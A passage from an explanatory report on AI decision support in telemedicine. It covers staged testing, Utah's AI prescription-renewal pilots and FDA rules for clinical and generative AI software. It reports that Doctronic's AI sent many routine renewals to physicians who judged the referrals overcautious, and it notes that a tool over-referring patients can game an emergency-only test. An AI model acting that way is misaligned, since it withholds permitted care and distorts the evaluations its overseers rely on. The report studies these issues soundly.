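Supporters of review argue that a licensed clinician must answer for a diagnosis, and that a doctor knows things the software doesn't. The evidence partly supports them. The reviewers of guardrailed AMIE removed invented details, and the supervisors in Boston stepped in twice over possible emergencies. At Cedars-Sinai, physicians noticed when a patient's story had changed. Vedadi and colleagues treat a doctor's approval as the condition for letting a conversational AI work with patients.

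Sceptics reply that the doctor may add nothing, or may make things worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) raises this possibility. Sceptics can point to the edits that lowered the quality of AMIE's diagnoses, the physicians' lower ratings at Cedars-Sinai, the 16 surveys from Boston, and the trials in *AI Consilium*, where doctors with an AI did not automatically outperform the AI alone. A doctor who signs a file without reading it is formally accountable for it but doesn't protect the patient.

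How much a review helps depends heavily on what the reviewer can do, though both sides tend to treat review as one thing. In the simulated AMIE study, the doctors could not speak to the patient. They reread a file that the AI had already analysed, and their edits rarely improved the diagnosis. The physicians at Cedars-Sinai added most when the video call gave them new information. This suggests that reviewers are most useful when they can get more information and least useful when they only reread the same text. For the woman with the cough, the colleague with the stethoscope made the decisive contribution. If her remote doctor had only read the summary, he would probably have agreed with the tool, whether or not it was right.

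A service can measure how well its own review works without settling this argument in general. It can log whether the doctor opened the proposal and what changed afterwards. It can also add past cases with known errors to a training queue, along with enough correct cases, and count how many errors its doctors catch and how many correct cases they wrongly change. The calculation requires only those two rates and the tool's own error rate.

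## How a service is tested before and after release

Developers and hospitals test a decision support tool in stages because no single test measures both how often it errs and how many of those errors the service's doctors catch. They run the tool on past cases, let it run silently alongside normal care, use it under supervision, compare it with ordinary care in a controlled trial, and then release it more widely while monitoring the results. The tool has more influence on patients at each stage, so a fault found early harms fewer people.

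### From past cases to wider release

The developer first runs the tool on stored records of patients whose diagnosis is known and compares its answers with those diagnoses. This costs little and can cover thousands of patients, including those with rare diseases. Each record has to stop at the moment when the tool would have given its advice. If the file of the woman with the cough still contains the X-ray report from the next day, the tool gets credit for a diagnosis that someone else made. The test cases should also come from a later period or a different hospital than the cases used to build the tool. Even when the test meets these conditions, it has a large gap, because the records contain only what earlier doctors wrote down. If the tool's interview includes a question about swollen ankles, the developer can't supply the patient's answer unless a doctor happened to record it.

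In silent running, also called shadow mode, the tool receives live data but writes its advice to a log that the treating clinicians don't see. The hospital learns whether laboratory results arrive in time, how often a search of the record fails, and how many warnings to expect on an ordinary day. For example, if the tool flags 15% of a service's 400 daily video visits, doctors would face 60 warnings a day. Silent running can't show whether doctors would follow good advice or resist bad advice, since they don't see it. It also creates an ethical problem, because the log may contain an emergency that the clinicians have missed. Someone outside the treating team should read the urgent entries the same day and have permission to step in, even though each intervention slightly distorts the test results.

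Testing an online interview can always affect patients, since the questions alone may worry or reassure them. But the service can withhold its conclusions, as the researchers in Boston did with AMIE's treatment plans.

Supervised use shows how real patients and doctors behave with the tool and what they misunderstand. Its results reflect both the tool and the supervisor. If a doctor corrects a dangerous dose the tool suggested, the patient is unharmed but the tool has still failed, so the service has to count corrections as well as injuries. There is also usually no comparison group, so a low rate of complications may only mean that the patients were not very ill.

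A controlled trial compares care with and without the tool by randomly assigning patients, clinicians or whole clinics to each. Assigning patients is the simplest design, but a doctor who treats patients in both groups may apply what they learned from the tool to all of them, which shrinks the measured difference. Assigning clinicians avoids this but requires a larger trial, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. A trial can show that the tool caused an improvement, but it is rarely large enough to detect uncommon harm, and its result applies to the version of the tool and the kind of clinic tested.

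Wider release brings enough patients to reveal rare problems, if someone looks for them. Patients who get worse may go to another hospital, where doctors may never connect the illness with advice from a website. A service can find some of these cases by contacting a random sample of patients a week or two later. It can also open the tool to one group of clinics at a time, in random order, and use the clinics still waiting as a comparison.

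### The rule of three

If a harmful event has a true rate of p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. In the AMIE clinic study, none of the 100 chats met the criteria for a safety stop, so the upper limit is 3%. With 250 cases and no events, the limit would be 1.2%. To exclude a rate above 1 in 10,000, a service needs about 30,000 cases without an event. If one event occurs, the limit rises to about 4.7 ÷ n, and the service needs about 47,000 cases.

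If a service harms none of its first 250 patients, its true harm rate could still be as high as 1.2%, which would mean 1,200 patients harmed a year in a service that treats 100,000.

The rule assumes that reviewers notice every event. If they notice only 70%, the limit for 250 cases is 3 ÷ (0.70 × 250), or 1.7%. It also assumes that later patients resemble the first ones. Early users of a new service are often younger and healthier than patients later referred by a doctor or insurer, so the first few hundred cases can make the service look safer than it will be.

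### When the software or the record changes

A test result applies only to the version of the service that was tested. A supplier can replace the language model behind a product without changing the product's name, and much smaller edits can also affect results. In Cuturrufo and colleagues' work on reading hospital records, adding one hint raised GPT-5.6 Luna's overall score but made it less accurate on charts without evidence. A developer who looked only at the overall score could have released the change without noticing that decline.

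A change at the hospital can also break a tool whose own software has stayed the same. Suppose the hospital moves its blood tests to a new laboratory, which files creatinine under a different code. The tool now finds no kidney result for the woman with the cough. If its developer wrote it to continue without one, the warning about a lower dose disappears for every patient with failing kidneys. A new type of patient can also cause errors, because a tool's starting figure for each disease fits the people it was set up for.

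A service can detect some of these faults within a day by monitoring the right figures. If the share of patients without a kidney result normally stays near 5% and jumps to 40% on the morning of the laboratory change, that is enough reason to switch off dosing advice, long before injuries could be counted. It is also useful to monitor the share of cases at each triage level and the share of proposals that doctors reject, though a drop in rejections can mean either better advice or less attentive doctors.

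Before a planned update, the developer should test the new version on a fixed set of past cases, including every case that an earlier version got wrong. The total score is not enough because it can hide new errors. If the old version was right in 900 of 1,000 cases and the new one in 910, the update may have fixed 40 cases and broken 30, and someone has to review those 30. The new version can then run alongside the old one for a short period without showing its results to users, with the old version kept ready in case the developer needs to switch back.

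The count for the rule of three also restarts after a change, unless the change could not have affected the harm in question. If two versions each have 250 cases without that harm, the limit is 1.2% for each version, not 0.6% for both combined. A service whose supplier updates the model every month may never collect 30,000 cases on one version, so its contract should at least require advance notice of changes. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises a related warning about "scope creep" from Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford. Once a health service has adopted a tool, she warns, the vendor may make significant changes with less scrutiny than the original received.

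### Whether patients do better

Few studies have tested decision support and telemedicine together and measured patients' health. Wiwatkunupakarn, Aramrat and colleagues (2023), in *The Integration of Clinical Decision Support Systems Into Telemedicine*, searched for studies published from 2015 to 2021 of patients with several chronic conditions in primary care. They screened 829 publications and found seven studies that qualified. The evidence that these services improved health was inconsistent.

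The seven studies are hard to combine because they tested such different things. One American study enrolled 128 older veterans and looked at whether a tool for cutting unnecessary drugs improved conversations with their doctors and corrected their medication lists. An Indian trial followed 3,324 people with uncontrolled blood pressure or diabetes for a year and measured both conditions. A Brazilian study covered 4,211 patients but reported user satisfaction as its outcome. Three of the seven had a high risk of bias because they did not assign participants at random. The review reports three randomised trials in its text but lists a fourth, from England, in its table.

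None of the seven tools was used for prevention, and Wiwatkunupakarn and colleagues call for more work on diagnosing several conditions and on tools that patients use directly. Those are the uses now spreading fastest. All seven studies appeared before chatbots based on large language models were in general use, so they provide little evidence for or against current products.

The most extensive testing of a language model in routine care comes from Penda Health in Nairobi, whose clinicians see patients in person. It followed nearly the full sequence, starting with scoring past cases, then an early version, then adjusted alerts, and finally a comparison by Korom and colleagues of 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians rated the visits for errors and found fewer among clinicians who had the tool.

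The later randomised trial by Agweyu and colleagues found no such gain in patients' health. Treatment failed in about 2% of patients in each group. The two results are compatible, because an error in treating a cold counts fully in a review of the notes even if the patient recovers.

Such a low failure rate also makes a benefit hard to detect. A trial that assigns individual patients needs about 2,300 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.0%, and about 10,800 for a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%. A trial that assigns clinicians, as this one did, needs more patients. The result therefore doesn't show that the tool is useless, but fewer recorded errors are not enough to show that patients' health improved. A telemedicine service has even less reason to assume a benefit from the Kenyan figures, because its clinicians cannot examine the patient to check what the tool proposes.

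### How Utah staged its prescription pilots

Utah is testing a tool that acts rather than only advising, so in the later phases a mistake reaches the pharmacy before any doctor sees it. The terms of the test are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although the title calls it a draft, the parties signed the agreement in October 2025, and the service went live in January 2026.

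After confirming their identity, the patient photographs the old label or pill bottle. The software reads the drug and dose from the photo and compares them with the national dispensing history. If the history shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor. Otherwise the AI asks what the drug is for and whether it works. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and overdue blood tests. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and send it to one of Doctronic's physicians.

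In the second phase, the signed agreement requires physicians to review every decision for the next 1,000 patients, after each renewal has gone out. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes the same rule, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check a 10% sample in this phase. Sampling begins only in phase three, at 5 to 10% of renewals a month.

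| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew about 190 common drugs | Renew psychiatric maintenance drugs | Start and renew acne creams and gels |
| Review before the pharmacy | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Review afterwards | Every decision for the next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 500 patients, daily |
| Later review | 5–10% of renewals a month | Monthly random sample | Weekly sample |
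| Required agreement with physicians | No figure in the agreement | Above 98%, then above 99% | At least 95% |

The office has since changed the first threshold. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, drugs now advance in groups, each after 250 prescriptions within that group, and the office still has to approve the step. This is an improvement because the original 250 patients, spread over 190 drugs, would have supplied little more than one case per drug, and the blood thinners could have moved to automatic renewal based on reviews of allergy tablets and vitamins. A group that patients rarely request will now stay under full review for longer.

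Phase three relies on a small sample, so rare errors can take a long time to find. Suppose Doctronic renews 2,000 prescriptions a month and two of them are dangerous. A random 10% sample has a 19% chance of including at least one of the two. Over a year, with 24 dangerous renewals, the chance rises to 92%, but by then most of the 24 patients have received the drug. With a 5% sample, the chance over a year is 71%. These figures assume that the reviewer recognises the error when they see it.

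### The first five months

The state published results for the first five months in May. TechTarget and Fierce Healthcare both report that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a recent laboratory result. The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who considered this justified in 69% of them and overcautious in 31%. For every 100 requests, that gives:

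| Decision by the AI | Physician's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 66 |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 6 |
| Pass to a physician | Agreed | 19 |
| Pass to a physician | Overcautious | 9 |

Neither news account gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The pilot was still in a phase meant for 250 patients, so the total was probably in the hundreds at most. A sample of that size gives an imprecise estimate. For example, if physicians had reviewed 100 recommended renewals and agreed with 91, the true rate could be anywhere from about 84% to 95%.

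The results also include a more favourable figure of 97%, the share of all recommended renewals that at least one of two physicians found appropriate. The second physician reviewed cases in which the first wanted more information, which can only raise the score. The results include no second review of the 91% that the first physician approved, though another doctor might have objected to some of them. Both physicians also relied on the information the AI had gathered, so neither could spot a fact that the patient had left out.

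The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. Their employer benefits from high agreement, and doctors who see a proposal first tend to accept it, so the figures are likely to make the tool look better than it is, even if every reviewer was honest. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This could mean that the AI performs like a doctor, but it could equally mean that doctors differ so much about renewals that agreement with one of them is a poor measure of safety. The state has started an independent evaluation, which could help settle this if its reviewers decide each case before they see the AI's answer.

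The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires 98% of Legion, and neither Doctronic's 91% nor the 97% would have met that requirement. The Doctronic agreement lists agreement with physicians as a measure but sets no minimum for it.

About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. The disagreements up to then carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk on a published scale. Outside security testers had found possible weaknesses when someone deliberately tries to mislead the system, but the office considered harm to typical users unlikely. Because a physician checked every renewal before it was sent, these findings are good evidence that the supervised service was not causing obvious harm, but weak evidence about what will happen once the check comes after sending.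 The office also had no robust evidence of benefit, since it had planned most of those measurements for later phases. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), issued in May on access to records, adds that nobody knows how people who choose the service differ from other patients.

Co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the requests it had been too cautious about. That would help the 9 patients in 100 who waited for a doctor unnecessarily, but it could also approve requests from some of the 19 whom a doctor needed to see. The 91% figure applies to the system before any such change. The state said it welcomed overcaution in a new system and was in no hurry to reduce it.

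### The medical board's demand to suspend

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended an immediate suspension in a letter dated 20 April, which 11 of its 14 members signed. An Associated Press report placed the letter in March. The board argued on medical grounds that every refill requires a fresh assessment of the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

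Utah DOPL and OAIP, the state's licensing division and its AI office, refused the next day. They replied that a physician was approving every renewal, that the AI asked about the points the board had listed, and that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. The office could cancel the pilot at any time. They invited the board to review the agreement and escalation figures with them, and complained that the letter had bypassed the rules on open meetings.

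The reply is convincing about the first phase, because suspension would have removed little risk while a physician approves each renewal. It is much less convincing about the phases that worried the board, because the state promised that Doctronic would have to show "consistent safety" before moving on but didn't define the term. The American College of Physicians wanted a stricter condition and opposed any move to autonomous renewals without clear, independently validated evidence that they are safe and effective.

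Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, said in the Associated Press report that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch. As of July, the only publication on Doctronic's technology was a study by the company's own scientists of 500 telehealth consultations. In that study, the AI's first diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan in 99.2%. Diagnosing a new urgent complaint is a different task from noticing that an old prescription no longer suits a patient, so the study provides little evidence about renewals. Doctronic could have tested renewals without risk to patients by running its AI on a clinic's past requests and counting how many it approved that a doctor had refused.

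Because of the dispute, the state and the board set up a joint working group that now discusses new proposals, and the office removed flecainide and the painkiller ingredient butalbital from Doctronic's list. The agreement's first term ended in October 2026, and the office says any continuation requires a new decision.

### First prescriptions for acne

*Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that Utah announced new pilots and outside evaluators in October 2026. In the most ambitious pilot, which goes beyond renewals, Nolla Health's app can diagnose mild or moderate acne in adults and issue a first prescription for a cream or gel, according to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026). The app uses photos of the face and structured questions, and can choose only from treatments approved in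 advance. The pilot runs until 5 October 2027.

Acne is a sensible place to start because a photo shows most of what a doctor needs and the wrong cream seldom does lasting damage. The danger is greater for some patients and treatments. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires the system to block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne. It also excludes tablets, including isotretinoin, which can cause serious birth defects.

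Accounts of the supervision differ in detail. ASCO AI in Oncology describes one physician approving each of the first 100 patients' prescriptions, then daily reviews and later a weekly sample. The office's general rules for such pilots require two independent physicians at first, weekly reviews in the second stage and a monthly sample of at least 10% in the third. They also require a company to report a severe event within 24 hours and return the system to full physician review. Auditing firms and academic health organisations also check decision logs without patients' names and try to break the safeguards. These checks provide some of the independent evidence that Doctronic's first results lacked.

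A pilot can leave the first stage only if it agrees with physicians at least 95% of the time and misses no exclusions. Nolla says that clinicians already agree with more than 96% of its recommendations. Catching exclusions matters more for safety, but the first 100 patients provide little evidence about it. If 10 of them are pregnant or have another reason for exclusion and the system stops all 10, the true rate of missed exclusions could still be as high as 26%. If evaluators instead send in 300 simulated patients who should be excluded and the system stops every one, that upper limit falls to 1%, at least for patients who answer the questions truthfully.

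## When the tool is regulated as a medical device

Utah can waive its own laws for companies that test AI on patients, but not federal device law. Under that law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Device makers have to follow quality rules and report serious injuries. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most class I devices need no review before sale. The maker of a class II device usually has to show that the device is as safe and effective as one already on the market, and the maker of a class III device has to prove that the device itself is safe and effective.

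In 2016 Congress excluded some decision support software from the definition of a medical device. Developers of excluded tools have none of these duties.

### The four criteria in US law

The exemption is part of the 21st Century Cures Act, the law that also bans information blocking. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains its four criteria, and software has to meet all of them. In shortened form, they are:

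1. The software does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns or signals from systems that take measurements of the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives one recommendations, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

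The criteria apply to each function of a product separately. The FDA lists warnings about drug interactions and allergies among the functions that meet the third criterion. The card that warned the remote doctor about amoxicillin can therefore fall outside device regulation if it shows its source. If the same product analysed a photo of a rash, that function would be a device, because an ordinary phone picture counts as a medical image once software analyses it for a medical purpose.

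A single oxygen reading that the woman with the cough types into a form is medical information, while a continuous stream from the same oximeter is a pattern. The FDA accepts that the two lie on a continuum, and its examples put the line somewhere between daily and hourly readings. Software that checks hourly oxygen and heart rate readings for signs of deterioration doesn't meet the first criterion. Software that predicts a hospital stay for heart failure from daily readings meets it, though the FDA still treats it as a device for other reasons. The examples don't show whether four readings a day would count as a pattern.

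### What the January 2026 guidance changed

The FDA issued its current guidance on 6 January 2026 and a slightly corrected version on 29 January. FDA guidance explains how the agency interprets the law, but it does not bind companies or the FDA. According to the law firm Covington, critics of the previous 2022 version had argued that it added conditions not in the statute.

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software counted as a medical device if it gave one recommendation instead of a list. To avoid this, a developer might have had to add unsuitable options, such as antibiotics that no doctor should choose for a woman who is allergic to penicillin and takes warfarin. The FDA now tolerates a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is a tool that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms,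 recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

The FDA still holds that a single recommendation fails the third criterion, but it chooses not to apply its rules, a policy called enforcement discretion. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the agency can withdraw this discretion if it sees a need. Covington adds that the guidance doesn't explain how a developer should judge whether only one option is appropriate. Lists may also be safer than single recommendations, because a doctor has to compare the options instead of just accepting one. This is plausible but untested, since the trials of automation bias did not compare the two formats.

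The FDA has also relaxed its position on risk scores. In 2022 it considered any score for a specific disease a device function. It has since deleted that statement and now gives examples of scores it does not intend to regulate, such as a prediction of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The same score becomes a regulated device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours, or if it uses genetic data without established relevance. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the acceptable time frame is unclear. The FDA's examples include predictions for 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, but it remains unclear whether a seven-day prediction would be regulated.

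Developers can now meet the fourth criterion with a less detailed explanation. They should still describe the software's purpose, inputs and method, the data behind the method, and the results of validation studies. But the description of the method can be a summary suited to the user, with the most important information first. This is sensible because a doctor between two video visits won't read a technical report.

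The FDA can still find an explanation inadequate. In one example, software that ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies is a device because it doesn't provide the full study reports or identify the studies that best match the patient. In another, the developer discloses that it trained its algorithm on 100,000 cases from ten sites but doesn't say which variables influenced the recommendation. This software is also a device, because a large number of training cases doesn't help a doctor judge an individual recommendation.

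In 2022, the FDA treated software for time-critical use as failing the third criterion. It now relies mainly on the fourth, reasoning that a hurried doctor has no time to review the basis for a recommendation. It also cites automation bias, which it says increases when people have to act urgently. The result for developers is the same. Covington notes that the FDA still doesn't define "time-critical".

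In *What FDA Guidance Means For The Future Of Health Software*, Danzis and Dworkin (2026) consider the revisions more measured than some had expected. Gonzalez and Newberger are more worried. They agree that the FDA was sometimes too cautious about low-risk software, but question whether it has now put innovation before patient safety, since a risk score without proper validation can harm patients. Their concern is justified for scores in particular, because a doctor can compare a proposed antibiotic with a guideline but can't check from the chart whether a stated risk of 12% should have been 25%.

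### Four versions of one tool

Suppose a developer sells four versions of a tool that lists possible diagnoses for the woman with the cough, with a reason for each. The first version shows the list to her doctor, and the second shows it to her. The third shows her doctor a list that also draws on a continuous signal from her home oximeter. The fourth uses her symptoms and test results to estimate for the doctor how likely she is to need intensive care within 24 hours.

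| Version | Criterion 1: no images or signals | Criterion 2: medical information | Criterion 3: supports a professional | Criterion 4: basis open to review | Result in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List for a doctor | Meets | Meets | Meets | Meets if the explanation is adequate and the decision isn't urgent | Not a device |
| Same list for the patient | Meets | Meets | Fails | Fails | Device |
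| List using a continuous oximeter signal | Fails | Fails | Meets, unless it gives a directive or alarm | Meets, unless the use is urgent | Device |
| Event within 24 hours | Meets | Meets | Fails | Fails | Device |

The first version is close to two of the FDA's examples: a differential diagnosis based on symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, and a list of test and treatment options for adults with pneumonia symptoms. But if the developer tried to make the tool safer by adding an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the exemption would not cover the alarm, which would be a device. The FDA has good reason to want evidence that such an alarm works, but a developer may leave it out to avoid review.

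The first version is harder to classify if it uses a language model, because the model can write convincing reasons for its list that don't necessarily reflect how it arrived at the list. Links to guidelines would at least let the doctor check each suggestion against an outside source. But the guidance mentions AI only as one of several possible methods, so a developer can't be sure that such links are enough.

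The second version fails the third criterion because its user is a patient. On the statute's wording, it also fails the fourth because no professional reviews the basis for its recommendations. In practice, under an older policy, the FDA leaves some simple symptom checkers alone, such as those that use a checklist to suggest possible conditions and when to see a doctor. Covington notes that the January guidance set no new policy for patients' tools and that the boundary between exempt symptom checkers and regulated decision support remains unclear. MedTech Dive reports that commercial general-purpose chatbots don't currently fall under the FDA's oversight.

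As a result, patients may have less protection than doctors in practice, even though the law is stricter about tools for patients. The Oxford-led experiment gives little reason to think that patients can do the checking themselves. Supporters of lighter rules can argue that strict review would push people towards chatbots whose makers disclaim any medical purpose. That is an argument for regulating tools by how people use them, as well as by what their makers say they are for.

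The third version fails the first two criteria because it analyses a pattern. If it also alerted the doctor to a falling oxygen level, it would fail all four, as in the FDA's example of hourly readings. Gonzalez and Newberger explain that, under another guidance document from January, a wearable can display oxygen saturation without FDA review before sale if its maker sells it only for wellness and it doesn't guide medical action. The maker still has to validate values that look like clinical ones. If the woman types such a reading into the interview, the tool should ask which device it came from.

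The fourth version passes the first two criteria because it uses ordinary information from the chart. It fails the third because it gives a specific prediction that directs attention to one outcome, and the fourth because the doctor may have to act at once.

### Transparency rules for health records

A second set of US rules covers decision support built into certified record software. Since January 2025, a 2024 rule from ONC, the federal health IT office, has required suppliers to provide a description, often called a model card, of each predictive tool they offer. The card has 31 entries, including who developed and funded the tool, which patients it suits, what data the developer used, how well it performed in outside tests and how often it is updated. Suppliers must also publish a summary of how they manage the tool's risks.

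These duties apply whether or not the tool is a medical device. They don't require anyone to show that the tool works, and suppliers don't have to fill in the entries for another company's product. ONC's October 2026 rule repeals the model card requirement, probably from late December.

The case for repeal is that few doctors will read 31 entries during a visit, while suppliers must keep them all current. But a hospital's quality team can read them once, before buying the tool. If the team learns that a pneumonia score was tested only on inpatients, for instance, it knows to test the score on patients at home before using it there. After the repeal, a hospital that wants this information should require it in the contract. The FDA's fourth criterion still gives developers a reason to explain their tools, but only if they want the exemption.

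### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

A spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component by September 2026, but none that used generative AI. Generative AI produces text, images or other content, and includes chatbots built on large language models.

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. It is not guidance, or even draft guidance, and a developer can't rely on it to show that a product is legal. It changes no policy, sets no expectations for evidence, and doesn't address whether the FDA has the legal power to adopt its ideas. Formal rules may take a long time. The FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and important guidance followed only years later, according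 to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

#### Two axes of risk

The paper rates each function on two axes. The first is how independently it acts, with four levels listed by Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*: giving information, directing someone to act, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting with full autonomy. The second is how serious the consequences are if someone relies on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) and MedTech Dive give examples from the paper, which show that the two can vary separately:

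| What the software does | Lower consequences | Higher consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Tells someone what to do | Suggests hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy | Advises whether chest pain needs emergency care |
| Acts on its own | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke |

A developer can't lower the rating by choosing softer words. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an output can direct action without using the words "should" or "recommend", and that adding "talk to your doctor" may not change this. A conversation can also begin with general information and end with an instruction. The FDA is considering higher ratings for tools used by patients, who are less able to recognise an error.

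The paper treats advice to seek too much care, as well as too little, as a possible harm. A tool that sent everyone to hospital would score well on a test that counted only missed emergencies. Counting both kinds of error would matter for a service like ChatGPT Health, which often recommended more care than necessary when researchers tested it.

The axes describe risk better than a division into devices and exempt software. But Covington points out that they don't establish whether a function is a device, how much evidence each level of risk requires, or how the levels relate to the three existing device classes.

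#### Tests modelled on medical training

Nobody can test generative AI on every sentence a patient might type, so the FDA suggests assessing it somewhat like a doctor, who passes exams and then works under supervision without having seen every possible case.

The developer would first run the finished product through standard tests, which the paper calls benchmarking. Innolitics proposes ten subjects for these tests, including recognising emergencies, staying within the product's purpose, admitting uncertainty, gathering information, calculating doses, giving consistent answers and performing equally well for different groups of patients. Several match faults found in earlier studies. For instance, the test on measurements would cover unit conversions, and repeated runs would show whether the model gives different orders for the same patient.

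The developer would then confirm the results under more realistic conditions, perhaps with past cases, a silent run in which clinicians don't see the tool's output, trained actors playing patients, clinicians' review of real cases, or a study that follows patients. The FDA doesn't expect every product to need such a study. If a question has no single correct answer, the developer might judge the tool against the consensus of a group of clinicians or the performance of a typical clinician.

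An exam doesn't have to test every skill a doctor needs, because doctors also spend years with patients. A language model can pass without those other skills, which weakens the comparison with doctors. In the Oxford-led study, high exam scores did not carry over to conversations with users. The second stage is therefore essential for a tool that patients use, and actors or simulated patients may not be enough, since people with real symptoms leave out different things.

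Lenz is also sceptical, because the two stages are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already perform, and she doubts that new names will make the work clearer. She thinks the paper skips the earlier question of how a developer should specify what a product with open-ended inputs has to do. Without that specification, the developer has no basis for a passing score.

#### More reliance on monitoring after release

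The paper's most important question is whether the FDA should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" in return for closer monitoring after release. A developer could repeat the standard tests at intervals, have independent clinicians review a sample of real cases, and watch for declining performance. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) links this idea to the difficulty of fully testing open-ended systems that keep changing. Monitoring can cover the versions that patients use, even if they differ from the one studied before release.

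But monitoring finds an error only after a patient has been exposed to it. The share of serious errors that a random review finds is:

share found = share of cases reviewed × share of errors that reviewers recognise

If reviewers check 5% of cases and recognise 70% of the serious errors in them, they find 0.05 × 0.70 = 3.5% of all serious errors, or about one in 29. On average, about 28 patients are affected by such errors before reviewers find the first one. That may be acceptable for a tool that recommends creams for poison ivy, but not for one that decides who can stay at home with chest pain. Closer monitoring can make up for missing evidence only when errors do limited harm or someone can catch them in time.

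The FDA already allows this exchange on a small scale. Companies in its TEMPO pilot can collect data from real use without the usual authorisation before sale, according to MedTech Dive. One of them, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone through an AI voice agent. Lenz writes that outside such pilots, the FDA has suggested that later data could fill gaps in early evidence, but has been reluctant to accept this in practice.

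Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she welcomed the focus on monitoring because she thinks current standards are too loose. She considers vendors responsible for keeping their products working, but said that in her experience they don't always do so. The paper does not settle how manufacturers, hospitals and others would share the work.

#### Models from another company

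Many developers build on a language model they don't control. Under the FDA's approach, they would have to test the finished product, including its instructions and safeguards, rather than just cite the model's general scores. They would repeat the tests if the supplier updates the model. US law already lets the FDA approve some changes in advance through a "predetermined change control plan", but Hall Render notes that updates to generative AI may be hard to specify beforehand.

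The developer may also know little about how the supplier trained the model. The FDA therefore suggests that the supplier could voluntarily give the agency a confidential file describing the model's training data, known weaknesses and test results. Makers of medical products that use the model could refer to the file without seeing it. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive compares this to a drug-capsule manufacturer disclosing its ingredients to the FDA but not to customers. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use.

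The arrangement would help reviewers, but not a hospital that wants to know why its tool has changed. A large supplier may also see little reason to take part, since medicine is only a small part of its business. Developers can negotiate advance notice of updates and the right to keep using an old version for a time.

#### What doctors, telemedicine companies and industry want

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The American Medical Association called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups also want technology companies to be accountable for the safety of their products.

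The telemedicine industry's lobby group, ATA Action, supports the two axes and wants the FDA to regulate what a tool does rather than the technology behind it. Its main argument, as described in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026), is that the FDA should compare a tool with the care its users would otherwise get, not with an ideal visit to a doctor. In a rural area, the alternative may be a wait of several months or no care at all.

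This argument is sound, but it depends on who uses the tool. Suppose the tool misses 10 of 100 emergencies, a doctor misses 5, and people without access to care fail to recognise 40. If half the users have no other access to care, the tool cuts the number missed from 22.5 to 10. If only 5% lack access, it raises the number from 6.75 to 10. With these invented figures, the tool reduces missed emergencies only if more than one user in seven would otherwise get no care. A company that relies on this argument should therefore have to show who its users are and what care they had before.

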